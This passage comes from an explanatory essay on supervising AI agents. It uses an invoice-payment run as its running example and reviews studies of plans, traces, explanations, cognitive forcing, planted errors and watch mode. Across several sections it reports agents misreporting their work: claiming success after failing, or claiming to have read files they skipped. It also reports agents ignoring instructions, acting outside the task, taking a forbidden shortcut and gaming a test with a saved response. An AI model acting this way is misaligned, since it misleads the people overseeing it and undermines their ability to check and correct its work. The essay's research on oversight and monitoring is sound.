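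Felder and colleagues then had agents carry out all 32 plans. Every resulting program passed the researchers' tests of the required features, as did 16 programs that agents wrote without a plan. Joint planning therefore made no measurable difference to those features, but it did affect whether agents implemented what the developers had added, such as keeping deleted bookmarks for 30 days. Agents implemented 31 of 33 such additions in the Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 in the ordinary ones.

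Clearer plans may explain part of that gap, but Waypoint also instructs the agent to test each criterion and record the evidence, and the two groups' commitments differed. Approving a plan doesn't ensure that the agent will follow it, but an explicit check at the end of each phase probably helps.

### What a plan cannot reveal

A plan describes actions in general terms, but many errors are in the details. In a study by He and colleagues, the agent produced the wrong result in 235 of 717 cases where the plan had received top marks. In nearly half of these failures, it chose the right actions but filled in a wrong detail. For example, an agent might pay the right invoice to the wrong account. In the formative study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most frequent error was a mismatch between the action the agent described and the one it carried out, which users could not detect from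 the description alone.

Obstacles also appear after the user approves the plan. A website may be down or a product out of stock, and the agent has to improvise. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, when participants noticed during the currency task that the agent had missed a transaction, they couldn't go back and add a step.

People don't always know what they want at the start. Researchers using Cocoa often worked out what they wanted to explore after seeing the first results, and then changed their plans. Similarly, the manager might approve all 60 payments, then see that they would leave the company short of cash until Friday and want to delay the largest ones. She had no reason to write that into the plan beforehand. Joint planning suits settled, repetitive work better than exploration, but even in settled work people need a way to reopen the plan.

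### Delegation failures and the user's mandate

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, mostly from communities about coding or running AI models. The study looked for *delegation failures*, in which an agent handles a task differently from how the user expected. A language model identified 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 types. Checks against human judgement suggest that the model's labels were nearly always right but that it missed about a third of the failures.

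Seven of the types show how much can go wrong outside the plan. The invoice examples are invented.

| Type of failure | Share of reported failures | What it could look like in the invoice run |
|---|---|---|
| Running on without progress | 15.4% | The agent reloads the bank's page for an hour |
| Ignoring an explicit instruction | 13.0% | It pays an invoice that the manager told it to hold |
| Departing from the expected or agreed plan | 11.5% | It skips a check that the plan included |
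| Misreporting its actions | 10.3% | It reports 60 checks after making 12 |
| Acting outside the task | 7.5% | It "corrects" the supplier register to match an invoice |
| Planning badly | 1.8% | The plan has it pay invoices before matching them |
| Failing to adapt to events | 0.5% | It keeps paying after the manager's budget changes |

Of these, the manager could see only the bad plan before the run. But the percentages describe complaints, so she can't infer from them how often agents fail in each way. When Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, the types of failure that most people had encountered were not the ones that appeared most often on Reddit. Respondents also rated the more serious types as harder to notice. Nearly half of those ratings came from people who had never encountered the failure they were rating, so the ratings partly reflect what people imagine.

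Mittal and colleagues propose organising supervision around the user's *mandate*, meaning all her expectations for how the agent should carry out the task, including those she hasn't stated. Before the run, the interface could preview the whole workflow and let her correct it. During the run, it could group the agent's actions under the goals they serve and point out changes to what she agreed to. Afterwards, it could show evidence the system recorded, such as screenshots, so she doesn't have to rely on the agent's own account.

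They have not tested this proposal, and unstated expectations make it difficult. A manager who tells an agent to pay the suppliers expects the money to reach the suppliers' real accounts, but she is unlikely to think of saying so. An interface can't compare the agent's actions with an expectation that neither she nor the agent has put into words. A preview might make that expectation explicit if it showed where the agent would get each account number.

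### Planning the invoice run

Suppose the agent proposes this plan:

1. Match the 200 invoices with purchase orders and delivery records.
2. Select the invoices due this month.
3. Verify supplier details.
4. Pay the selected invoices.
5. Send a summary.

The manager immediately sees that step 2 should cover only this week. She also remembers that one supplier owes the company a refund for damaged goods, and adds a step to subtract it. Both errors concern what the agent should do, and she can correct them without opening an invoice, which makes the ten minutes she spent on the plan worthwhile.

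She doesn't question step 3 because she assumes it covers the account number. The agent may take it to mean checking the supplier's name and address, which are both correct on invoice 137. The altered account number isn't in the plan. If the agent listed all 60 account numbers, she would be back to reviewing 60 payments instead of one plan.

A more exact step 3 could stop the fraud: "Take every account number from the supplier register. If the invoice has a different one, hold the payment and tell me." She has to think of the risk before she can write this, but an interface could help by stating the plan's assumption that the account number on each invoice belongs to the supplier. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 214 people reviewing AI plans for writing tasks. Questions about a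 plan's assumptions reduced overreliance more than questions about what would happen if a step changed. The agent could also raise the matter itself. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a design in which the agent checks a plan for ambiguity before carrying it out and asks the user about any consequential choice that remains open. This would help only if the agent recognised "verify supplier details" as ambiguous.

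The agent then has to follow the improved step. In the Waypoint experiment, agents using ordinary plans failed to meet seven commitments, six of which concerned tests, final verification or delivering the work in stages. Comparing 60 account numbers before paying is the same kind of commitment. The manager should therefore add a condition to the plan that the payment software, not the agent, must compare each account number with the register before any money leaves and hold any payment where the two differ.

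## Making finished and ongoing work easy to check

The manager's new condition guards against one danger she happened to think of. She has to judge the rest of the agent's work from what the interface shows her, during the run or afterwards. An *explanation* gives the reasons for an action, for example that the agent paid invoice 137 because the goods had arrived and the amount matched the order. A *checkable record* lets a person test whether the result is right. For invoice 137, it would show the number of the account that received the money beside the one in the supplier register, with a link to each source.

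The manager could not discover the fraud by reading the explanation, even though it is true, but would find it in the record even if the agent gave no reasons. A trace falls between the two because it usually contains the evidence for a check but scatters it among hundreds of steps.

### Agents that report success after failing

The agent's final message is the quickest thing to read, but it is a poor guide to whether the task worked. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 361 desktop tasks in programs such as a web browser and a spreadsheet. It averaged 82.9, above the human reference of 72.4, but fell short of full marks on 71 tasks. In 64 of those, it finished by claiming success. It never declared a failure, although it had a command for doing so.

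When the agent claimed success, it was right 80.7% of the time. But it completed 80.3% of all tasks, so a supervisor would have learned almost nothing from the claim about whether a given task had worked. The agent's reasoning text was more informative. In one failed run, it wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles" before reporting that it was done. Similar phrases appeared in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones, though failed runs were also longer, so the phrases had more chances to appear. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence that the agent was strategically deceiving anyone.

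Often the agent doesn't look at the result. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes an agent that submitted a shopping return and received a fake confirmation planted by the researchers. It declared the job finished without opening the order to check its status. *Experience Rot* (2026) reports on runs in which agents relied on outdated experience of a tool and used it the old way. They succeeded in 94 of the 97 runs where they read back the result, and in one of the 184 where they didn't.

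A supervisor needs the same information, taken from the place where the result should appear. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test with simulated users, 56% of 800 failed tasks passed as done when the agent delivered its answer. The figure fell to 27% after a check of the website's actual state. For the invoice run, the supervisor would check the bank's own list of payments.

Agents also overstate how much work they have done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on twelve models to review sets of files, for example in a security audit. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though seeing a single distinctive line counted as reading it. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely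 claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

Skipping a file can be sensible, but the instructions asked the agents to report how they had chosen what to review. Software can easily catch this kind of misreport just by counting the files the agent opened.

### What people miss in a full trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies at Microsoft Research on how people find errors in an agent's work. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents. In the first study, participants ran the pizza, recipe and aquarium tasks in Magentic-UI at the same time, as they might at work. In the aquarium task, the agent had to work out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead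 of daily tickets for four visits.

Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. The most common error, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none worked out the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed.

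The final answer to this task is a single plausible sum of money, based on a guess made somewhere in a long list of steps. Participants complained that the reasoning text and screenshots were repetitive and hard to return to after a break. Some had doubts but didn't pursue them. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said this defeated the point, but decided to trust the agent anyway.

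Studying the trace for longer doesn't always help, because the trace can be wrong. In the pizza task, one participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two. The participant could have caught the error by checking the cart itself.

Ten out of 12 isn't a general failure rate for supervisors, because results varied by task. Only one of nine pizza orders went wrong, while five of ten attempts at a recipe-collecting task did. The study also had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the trouble came from the trace and how much from running three tasks at once.

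### Three shorter designs

In the next study, the researchers condensed finished traces by hand into three designs. Participants imagined they were returning to a task they had set earlier, and had to decide whether the agent's answer was correct. They could still consult the full trace.

| Design | What it showed | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers recognised | Average time on a wrong answer |
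|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, joined by arrows | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citation | A short written account, with phrases linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, and the assumptions the agent had made | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

Participants using the specification were the most accurate, but they also took the longest on wrong answers. They went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation design. They may have found more errors because the checklist led them to the evidence, or because they were confused and had to look. Some found it confusing, and one complained of having to go through the whole run anyway.

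The percentages correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, so the best and worst designs differ by six judgements. Each design was also tested on its own tasks, so the specification's errors may have been easier to spot. The researchers reasonably used the order of the three designs to choose what to test next, but that order doesn't establish that one design is better than another.

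Participants said they valued the specification's list of assumptions. One praised the design for showing what the agent couldn't find, and said the other two designs conveyed confidence in the result "when there really wasn't any".

### Why a reasonable process persuades people

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often defended it by citing the agent's method. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". These participants were comparing what the agent did with what they would have done themselves. That comparison misses errors of detail, as approving a plan does.

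A tidy flowchart makes an agent's steps easy to follow, so it can feel like strong evidence that the answer is right while barely changing the odds. Suppose one answer in five is wrong, and the steps look sensible in 95% of runs with right answers and 90% of runs with wrong ones. Seeing sensible steps should then lower a supervisor's estimate of the chance of error from 20% to 19%. Comparing the answer with its source can be much more informative. If the two agree for 98% of right answers but only 10% of wrong ones, seeing them agree should lower the estimate from 20% to about 2.5%.

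A smooth account also makes it hard to notice what is missing. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read an AI system's judgement of whether some behaviour was morally acceptable, along with its reasoning. The researchers had altered some of the reasoning by removing a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. When asked whether the reasoning contained an error, 69% of readers caught a contradiction and 66% an invented detail, but only 39% caught a missing step. Since 15.5% reported an error in sound reasoning, some of that 39% were probably guessing. Confident wording made people less likely to spot errors, while their trust in the system stayed about the same.

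The percentages may not carry over to agents' work, because people were making moral judgements about pictures and the question prompted them to look for errors. But the estimated aquarium price is similarly easy to miss, because nothing in the final sum looks wrong and the reader has to think to ask where the child's price came from.

### When explanations help

*Overreliance* means accepting a wrong answer from an AI system. Designers once hoped that explanations would reduce it by helping people notice bad reasoning and reject the answer. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with 1,626 recruits, who either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI system was about as accurate as an unaided person, so blindly following it would not have given the best results.

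People who saw the system's answer and its confidence did better than unaided people or the system alone. They were right 89% of the time on the beer reviews, compared with 82% for unaided people and 84% for the system. Adding an explanation didn't significantly improve accuracy further on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the system's preferred answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations written by a person didn't solve the problem either.

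Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In their maze example, if an AI system reports only that the maze has a way out, a person must solve the maze to check. If it also draws the path, she can follow the line to see whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than searching for the path herself.

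Most explanations in the experiments Fok and Weld reviewed showed something about how the system reached its answer, such as which words had most influenced it, but did not help the person check that answer. People given explanations outperformed both unaided people and the AI system in only five of the 29 comparisons in their table. Those were the five where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed verification. However, they classified the explanations themselves after the results were known, so the match is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would be.

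*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five maze studies with 731 people. Explanations made no difference to overreliance on easy mazes but reduced it on hard ones, where following a drawn path saved a lot of work. Overreliance also fell when the explanation was easier to check and when a correct answer earned more money. These results fit the rule that people check when it is worth the effort, and they suggest that the explanations in earlier experiments failed partly because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task.

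Mazes are easier to check than most agent work because you can see when a path is illegal. But Fok and Weld point out that if the question is which of three exits is nearest, a correct path to one exit doesn't show that the other two are further away. Similarly, a screenshot of an aquarium ticket price proves that the price exists, but not that this family would pay it.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) examines what an interface can offer when the supervisor can't verify the answer. Participants saw difficult science problems with answers from an AI system, half of which were wrong. Twenty-five people used each of five versions of the display.

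| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60% | 54% |
| The model's reasoning text | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of that text | 66% | 51% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

The one-sided argument led people to accept more right answers and more wrong ones, as Bansal's explanations did. Arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, which is a modest exception to the view that only verification helps. In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the reasoning text accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw nothing, so the results don't support the paper's description of that text as persuasive regardless of correctness. With 25 people per group, a gap of a few points could easily be chance.

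Verifying an agent's result is sometimes not enough. The fruit-fly researchers found that their agent had reached an acceptable final number by a forbidden shortcut. When the rules apply to the method as well as the result, the record has to include both.

### Testing a combined interface

In their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put the specification and the full trace on one screen. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, depending on whether the agent had met it, left it unknown or contradicted it. The agent's assumptions appeared below the requirements. Clicking any item took the reader to the relevant text and a highlighted screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four finished tasks with this interface and four with an ordinary trace. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

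The researchers reported their results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Outcome | Ordinary trace | Combined interface | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when participants recognised a wrong answer | 4.5 minutes | 3.8 minutes | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
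| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence after missing an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Participants who found an error did so about 41 seconds sooner with the combined interface, a medium-sized effect. Accuracy rose by two correct judgements out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that both extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers. When participants missed an error, their confidence in the mistaken judgement was over a point higher with the combined interface, a large effect.

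Twelve people are too few to settle any of these effects. The interval for time includes no saving. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, so the study didn't find an improvement, but it didn't rule one out. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero, and that result is based on 11 missed errors with each interface. It is a good reason to measure confidence in a larger experiment, but it is not enough to estimate how much confidence would rise.

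The design may partly explain why faster checking didn't catch more errors. Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have evened out the two conditions. The interface also showed a green tick when the trace wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement. The researchers suspect that these ticks added to the false confidence. Like the "matched" label on invoice 137, a tick shows a conclusion instead of the evidence.

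Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. This may be why the result differs from those of the maze studies, where easier checks reduced overreliance. People who follow the line in a maze check the whole answer, but people who click on a highlighted screenshot check only one part of it, and the agent's error may be in another.

*HANSEL* (2026), a study of interactive evidence for web agents, provides some support for the saving in time. Participants who verified answers correctly did so faster and with less perceived effort with interactive evidence than with the comparison interface. They could inspect evidence and correct errors in one place, while users of the comparison interface often had to move between websites and repeat the agent's actions.

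### Finding assumptions that nobody stated

The assumptions in these studies were useful partly because researchers had picked them out by hand. A real product would need software to pick them out. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* introduces AgentMonBench, which tests whether AI monitors can find the decisions in an agent's programming work that a user should verify, and point to the evidence. It has three parts, each with 100 examples.

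- *SpecGAP* deletes requirements from a task's instructions. The monitor has to notice which behaviours in the finished code the instructions no longer mention, such as how a test scores unanswered questions.
- *SilentSwap* changes what the code does in ways that the existing tests don't catch. For instance, it may replace a demand for exact matches with one for similar meanings.
- *FeedbackTrace* uses real sessions in which the user later objected to something. The monitor sees only what happened before the objection and has to identify the decision behind it.

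The same work proposes organising the evidence in an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, which groups each request in a session with the agent's subsequent actions and reply, and links every item to its source. The monitor reads the graph instead of the raw record and lists points for the user to verify. All eight models tested were better at locating the evidence with the graph, in all three parts of the test. For example, GLM-5.3's SilentSwap score for finding the altered code rose from 0.56 to 0.71 out of 1.

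The best monitor in FeedbackTrace still cited none of the reference evidence in 39 of the 100 sessions. Some models found more of the evidence but became slightly worse at describing the decision. A manager would be wrong to assume that a decision is safe because a monitor didn't list it.

The researchers also added their method to Codex and tried it on five research tasks based on real problems. In one, the agent's test of an online service had passed because it reused a saved response, and the added review disclosed that nobody had confirmed the live connection. In another, the review found that a new method had outscored the old one after a larger search, which made the comparison unfair. Codex disclosed none of the five problems without the review and all five with it. However, these are demonstrations on chosen cases, and AgentMonBench measures AI monitors, so we don't yet know whether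 such summaries help people catch more errors.

### A record for the invoice run

The finance manager's interface could replace each of the agent's claims with something she can test.

| What she wants to know | The agent's claim | A checkable record |
|---|---|---|
| Did the money go to the right account? | "Supplier details verified" | The account on the bank's payment list, beside the account in the register |
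| Did the agent check every supplier? | "All 60 checks complete" | A count, made by the software, of the register entries the agent opened |
| Did the payments go through? | "Payments submitted successfully" | The status of each payment, read from the bank afterwards |
| Did the agent fill any gaps? | "Due dates confirmed" | Two invoices with no due date, where the agent assumed 30 days, with links to both |

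The last row is the hardest to produce because the software has to recognise a guess, while the others need only counts and comparisons. No row should get a green tick based only on the agent's own report. Rows where two values differ should come first, so that the manager doesn't have to find invoice 137 among 59 matching pairs.

She could use the same table while the agent is working. Participants in the Magentic-UI study expected to leave an agent running and come back to it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest an overview of requirements that stays on screen and updates as the agent progresses, though nobody in their studies used one during a live run.

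Timing matters more for payments than for aquarium tickets. If the agent sends each payment as soon as it has matched the invoice, the table will show the two different account numbers for invoice 137 only after the €18,400 has gone. If the agent prepares all 60 payments first and sends them together, the manager can see the mismatch while the money is still in the company's account.

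## Adding deliberate friction

Suppose the agent has prepared all 60 payments, and the two account numbers for invoice 137 are at the top of the manager's screen. She can still release everything with one click. To guard against this, a designer can add *friction*, a step meant to make a person think before accepting or continuing.

Friction is useful only if it prompts evaluation. The manager can click through a box that reads "Are you sure?" without looking at any account numbers. If she instead has to give the packaging supplier's account number as listed in the register, she has to read the number that exposes the fraud. As a rough test, a step is mostly a delay if someone who ignored the evidence could complete it as quickly as someone who considered it.

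A designer can combine friction with checkable records, so that the manager spends less time searching and uses some of the time saved to judge what she has found.

### Forcing people to think before they accept advice

Doctors use checklists, diagnostic "time-outs" and rules that require them to exclude an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. Psychologists call such steps *cognitive forcing functions* because they interrupt a quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice. They suspected that people form a general impression of how good the system is and rarely weigh each recommendation, in which case a better explanation won't help those who don't read it.

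In their experiment, 199 people recruited online looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and gave reasons for them. In a quarter of the meals, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing a harmless ingredient.

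Some participants saw the suggestion and the explanation at once, and others had no AI help. The rest used one of three forcing designs:

- *Own answer first*: they decided unaided, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds.
- *Waiting*: they saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- *On request*: they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

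| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Got the whole decision right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| "The system was complex" (out of 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| "I found this task difficult" (out of 5) | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
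| "I would like to use this system frequently" (out of 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

Cognitive forcing cut overreliance by a quarter and more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient when the AI system was wrong. But people who had no advice found it almost twice as often as people who had both advice and forcing, so forcing offset only part of the harm from bad advice.

Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that people using the forcing designs did about five percentage points worse when the system was right, which cancelled most of the 19 points they gained when it was wrong. That loss may be due to chance. If both figures held at other error rates, forcing would raise accuracy only when the system was wrong more than about one time in five, and a good agent is wrong far less often. Friction is therefore easiest to defend where missing an error does much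 more harm than doubting a correct result, as with a payment to a fraudster.

People found the forcing designs more complex but no more difficult. They also wanted to use them less, though the difference was not statistically significant. But when the system was wrong, the people who did best tended to be those who liked and trusted it least. A company that chose its interface by user ratings could easily choose the one with which users miss the most errors.

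### Which forms could work with an agent

The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so designers can't use the experiment to choose among them. But some suit an agent much better than others.

Giving one's own answer first is impractical for a whole run, because the manager would have to reconcile 200 invoices herself. She could do it for a small part, for instance by writing down a rough total for the 60 payments before the agent shows its own. That takes a minute and would catch a duplicated batch, though not invoice 137.

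Making people wait looks like a weaker form of friction. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to form their own guess while they waited and then test the suggestion against it. Their participants had a photograph in front of them and nothing else to do, whereas a supervisor who has to wait for an agent usually turns to other work. In research on searching for rare objects, forcing people to wait before responding did not solve the problem of missed targets. A 30-second wait before each of 60 payments would take up half an hour of the manager's time and give her no new information.

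Offering help only on request assumes that the person can do the task without it. An agent has already done the work by the time anyone reviews it, so the nearest equivalent is to hide the agent's recommendation until the supervisor asks for it. A supervisor reviewing a payment would then see the evidence before the recommendation.

*Partial explanations* are another form of forcing. The system gives some of the reasoning and leaves the last inference to the person, in the hope that they will notice any mistake as they complete it. De Jong and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025). According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), people were less likely to rely on wrong answers when given partial solutions than when given no explanation, but complete solutions worked better still. Leaving out part of the solution makes the person think, but it also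 makes the answer harder to check. This agrees with the maze studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people relied less on wrong answers when checking was easy.

Almost all of this evidence concerns single recommendations. The trial closest to an agent's work is by Ghosh and colleagues, who tested questions about AI plans for writing tasks. Participants saw each plan with the draft the system had produced from it, and three of the five plans contained a planted error. Asking about a plan's assumptions reduced overreliance most. Participants had to pick a step and infer the assumption behind it, but this didn't increase cognitive load. They thought a question about what would happen if a key step changed was more helpful. Asking both questions may have been no better than asking one, or even worse.

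So two forcing steps aren't necessarily better than one, and users can't reliably tell which one helps them. But nobody in that trial supervised a running agent. The draft was already finished and followed the plan faithfully, and no money or files were at stake.

### Who benefits

People differ in how much they enjoy mental effort, a trait psychologists measure as *need for cognition*. Buçinca and colleagues split their participants at the median score and concluded that forcing mainly helped the high scorers. When the AI system was wrong, high scorers got the whole decision right 2% of the time without forcing and 11% with it. For low scorers, the figures were 3% and about 6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

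I find the inequality less clear than that conclusion implies.

On the simpler question of which ingredient to replace, high scorers improved from 8% to 29% and low scorers from 9% to 26%, both statistically significant gains. Finding a significant gain in one group but not the other also doesn't establish that the groups differ. High scorers did, however, like and trust the forcing designs less, while low scorers' ratings barely changed.

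Other studies suggest that need for cognition is an unreliable guide to who needs help. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when an AI system was wrong and reported low confidence, one kind of explanation reduced overreliance among people low in need for cognition but increased it among people high in the trait. *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric decisions about violence risk, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in the trait.

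The psychiatric result is a serious warning because those decisions resemble professional work more than decisions about meal photographs do. One possible explanation is that thinking harder helps only when the evidence can settle the question. Anyone who looks carefully at a photograph of a meal can see the bread, but a case file may contain nothing that reveals whether a patient will become violent. If this is right, friction will help a supervisor compare two account numbers more than it helps her decide whether an agent has written a good strategy.

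### Planting errors for supervisors to find

A person supervising a good AI agent has the same problem as an airport screener, who looks for weapons but almost never finds one. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which targets appeared in as few as 2% of images. People missed a larger share of the targets than when half the images contained one, and they decided sooner that nothing was there.

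Many airports use *threat image projection*. Software inserts a stored picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener learns immediately whether she caught it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* gives several reasons for the practice: screeners see threats more often, they get feedback the job otherwise lacks, which may motivate them, and their employer can measure their performance. In the United States, a screener whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

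Planted targets can improve the search for real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a T among L-like shapes. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary displays, and students got no feedback on these. In one version, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, which they circled in red after each answer. With these additions, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms remained rare.

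The improvement required more time. Students took 8% longer to decide that an ordinary display had no T. They also had to search a fifth more displays, and each extra display was followed by three seconds of feedback.

In later experiments in the same series, students searched for both a T and an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often the researchers had planted it. Eye tracking showed that students' eyes went more readily to shapes resembling the letter they had often seen planted, but that students didn't inspect more of the display. The feedback mattered less than the impression that targets were common.

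If supervisors respond in the same way, planting false account numbers in the invoice run would help the manager find false account numbers. It would do little to help her find duplicate invoices or missing refunds, and might draw her attention away from them. A company would have to plant examples of every error it cared about, which it can't do for errors nobody has thought of.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in agents' output and treating a missed one as a reason for a break, a change of task or retraining. They have not tested this, and they warn that employers could reuse the results to judge staff. A planted error could also slip through and take effect. Anthropic avoided this in the experiment with the coding testers by changing only the text on the screen, and a payment system would likewise have to keep planted invoices from reaching the bank.

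### Handing the task back for a while

A system can also add friction by returning a task to the person at certain times and then taking it over again, which is called *adaptive automation*. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996). Their flight simulation was much like the one in the complacency experiment and included an automated routine that monitored the engines.

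Halfway through the second of three 30-minute sessions, one group of participants had to watch the engines themselves for ten minutes. In another group, only those who had been missing too many failures had to do so. Both groups noticed more failures afterwards than participants whose automated monitoring stayed on throughout.

Spending ten minutes out of ninety on manual work is reasonable if the benefit lasts. The experiment tracked people for only about 40 minutes after the change, too short a time to tell whether the benefit of one spell of manual work would last a week. The participants were also monitoring gauges, and they could take over instantly because they already knew the state of the task. The finance manager would need the agent to reach a clean stopping point and give her, say, the next ten invoices with their orders and register entries. Processing them would be more work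 for her than ten minutes of monitoring, but it would refresh her memory of what a normal invoice looks like just before she reviewed the rest.

### Watch mode and driver monitoring

Some systems continue only while a person is present. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for the agent it launched in 2025, describes a "watch mode" that required users to supervise the agent on certain websites. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* reports that this mode paused the agent when the user became inactive. The agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser had a similar safeguard for sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*.

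The reviewer in Ars Technica's *We let OpenAI’s “Agent Mode” surf the web for us* encountered this safeguard while the Atlas agent was collecting contact details from a week of emails. A warning appeared that the agent would work only while the reviewer viewed the tab. The reviewer wrote that this "kind of ruined the point", having wanted to do something else in the meantime. When Atlas launched, Willison complained that the main defence against malicious websites seemed to be expecting the user to watch carefully at all times, though OpenAI's head of security published a fuller account of the defences the next day.

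OpenAI has withdrawn ChatGPT agent and Atlas. *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave 9 August 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working. *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes one replacement, which keeps working after the user has closed her computer and asks for confirmation before actions such as payments. OpenAI suggests using it to reconcile invoices. *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes another, which runs inside the app, where the user can choose to follow the page. Neither document mentions watch mode, so OpenAI has apparently dropped it in favour of asking for confirmation at particular moments.

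Watch mode checked only that the tab was open, which is a weak test of attention because the user could be reading her phone. Driver monitoring goes further, using a camera or steering-wheel sensor to detect when a driver looks away or lets go, then warning her until she responds. Yet on the Swedish test track, reminders to watch the road didn't stop some drivers from hitting an obstacle they were looking at. Becker and colleagues describe a similar failure in visual search, where researchers used an eye tracker to show people which parts of a display they hadn't yet looked at. This neither made the search more thorough nor reduced the extra misses that occur when targets are rare.

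These checks can get users to look at the screen again, but there is little sign that they help users judge what the agent is doing. Nobody appears to have published a trial of whether watch mode helps users catch errors. The checks may still be worth having, because an agent that stops when nobody is there can't spend the night acting on instructions hidden in a web page, and a user who is at her desk can at least press stop.

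### Objections to friction

People remove friction when they can. Many Claude Code users turned off their permission prompts, and a vendor may give up on a safeguard too, as happened with watch mode. Designers can protect the steps that matter by keeping them separate from the rest. In OpenAI's cloud browser, for example, a user can allow the agent onto every website, although OpenAI advises against it, and the agent is still supposed to ask before a payment. An employer can also lock the setting, but users who resent the step may then rush through it, giving the employer a false sense of security.

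It is less clear whether friction keeps working once people get used to it. Buçinca's participants used each design for only 13 meals, in a study that took about 15 minutes. Neither that experiment nor the trial with AI plans shows what happens after months of use. If a question always has the same answer, people will probably learn to answer it without thinking. A question that asks for the last four digits of the register's account number can't become entirely automatic, because the answer changes, but the manager could still learn to copy the digits without comparing them with anything. Planted errors should stay effective longer, since they work by making errors more common, but for agents that is also a guess.

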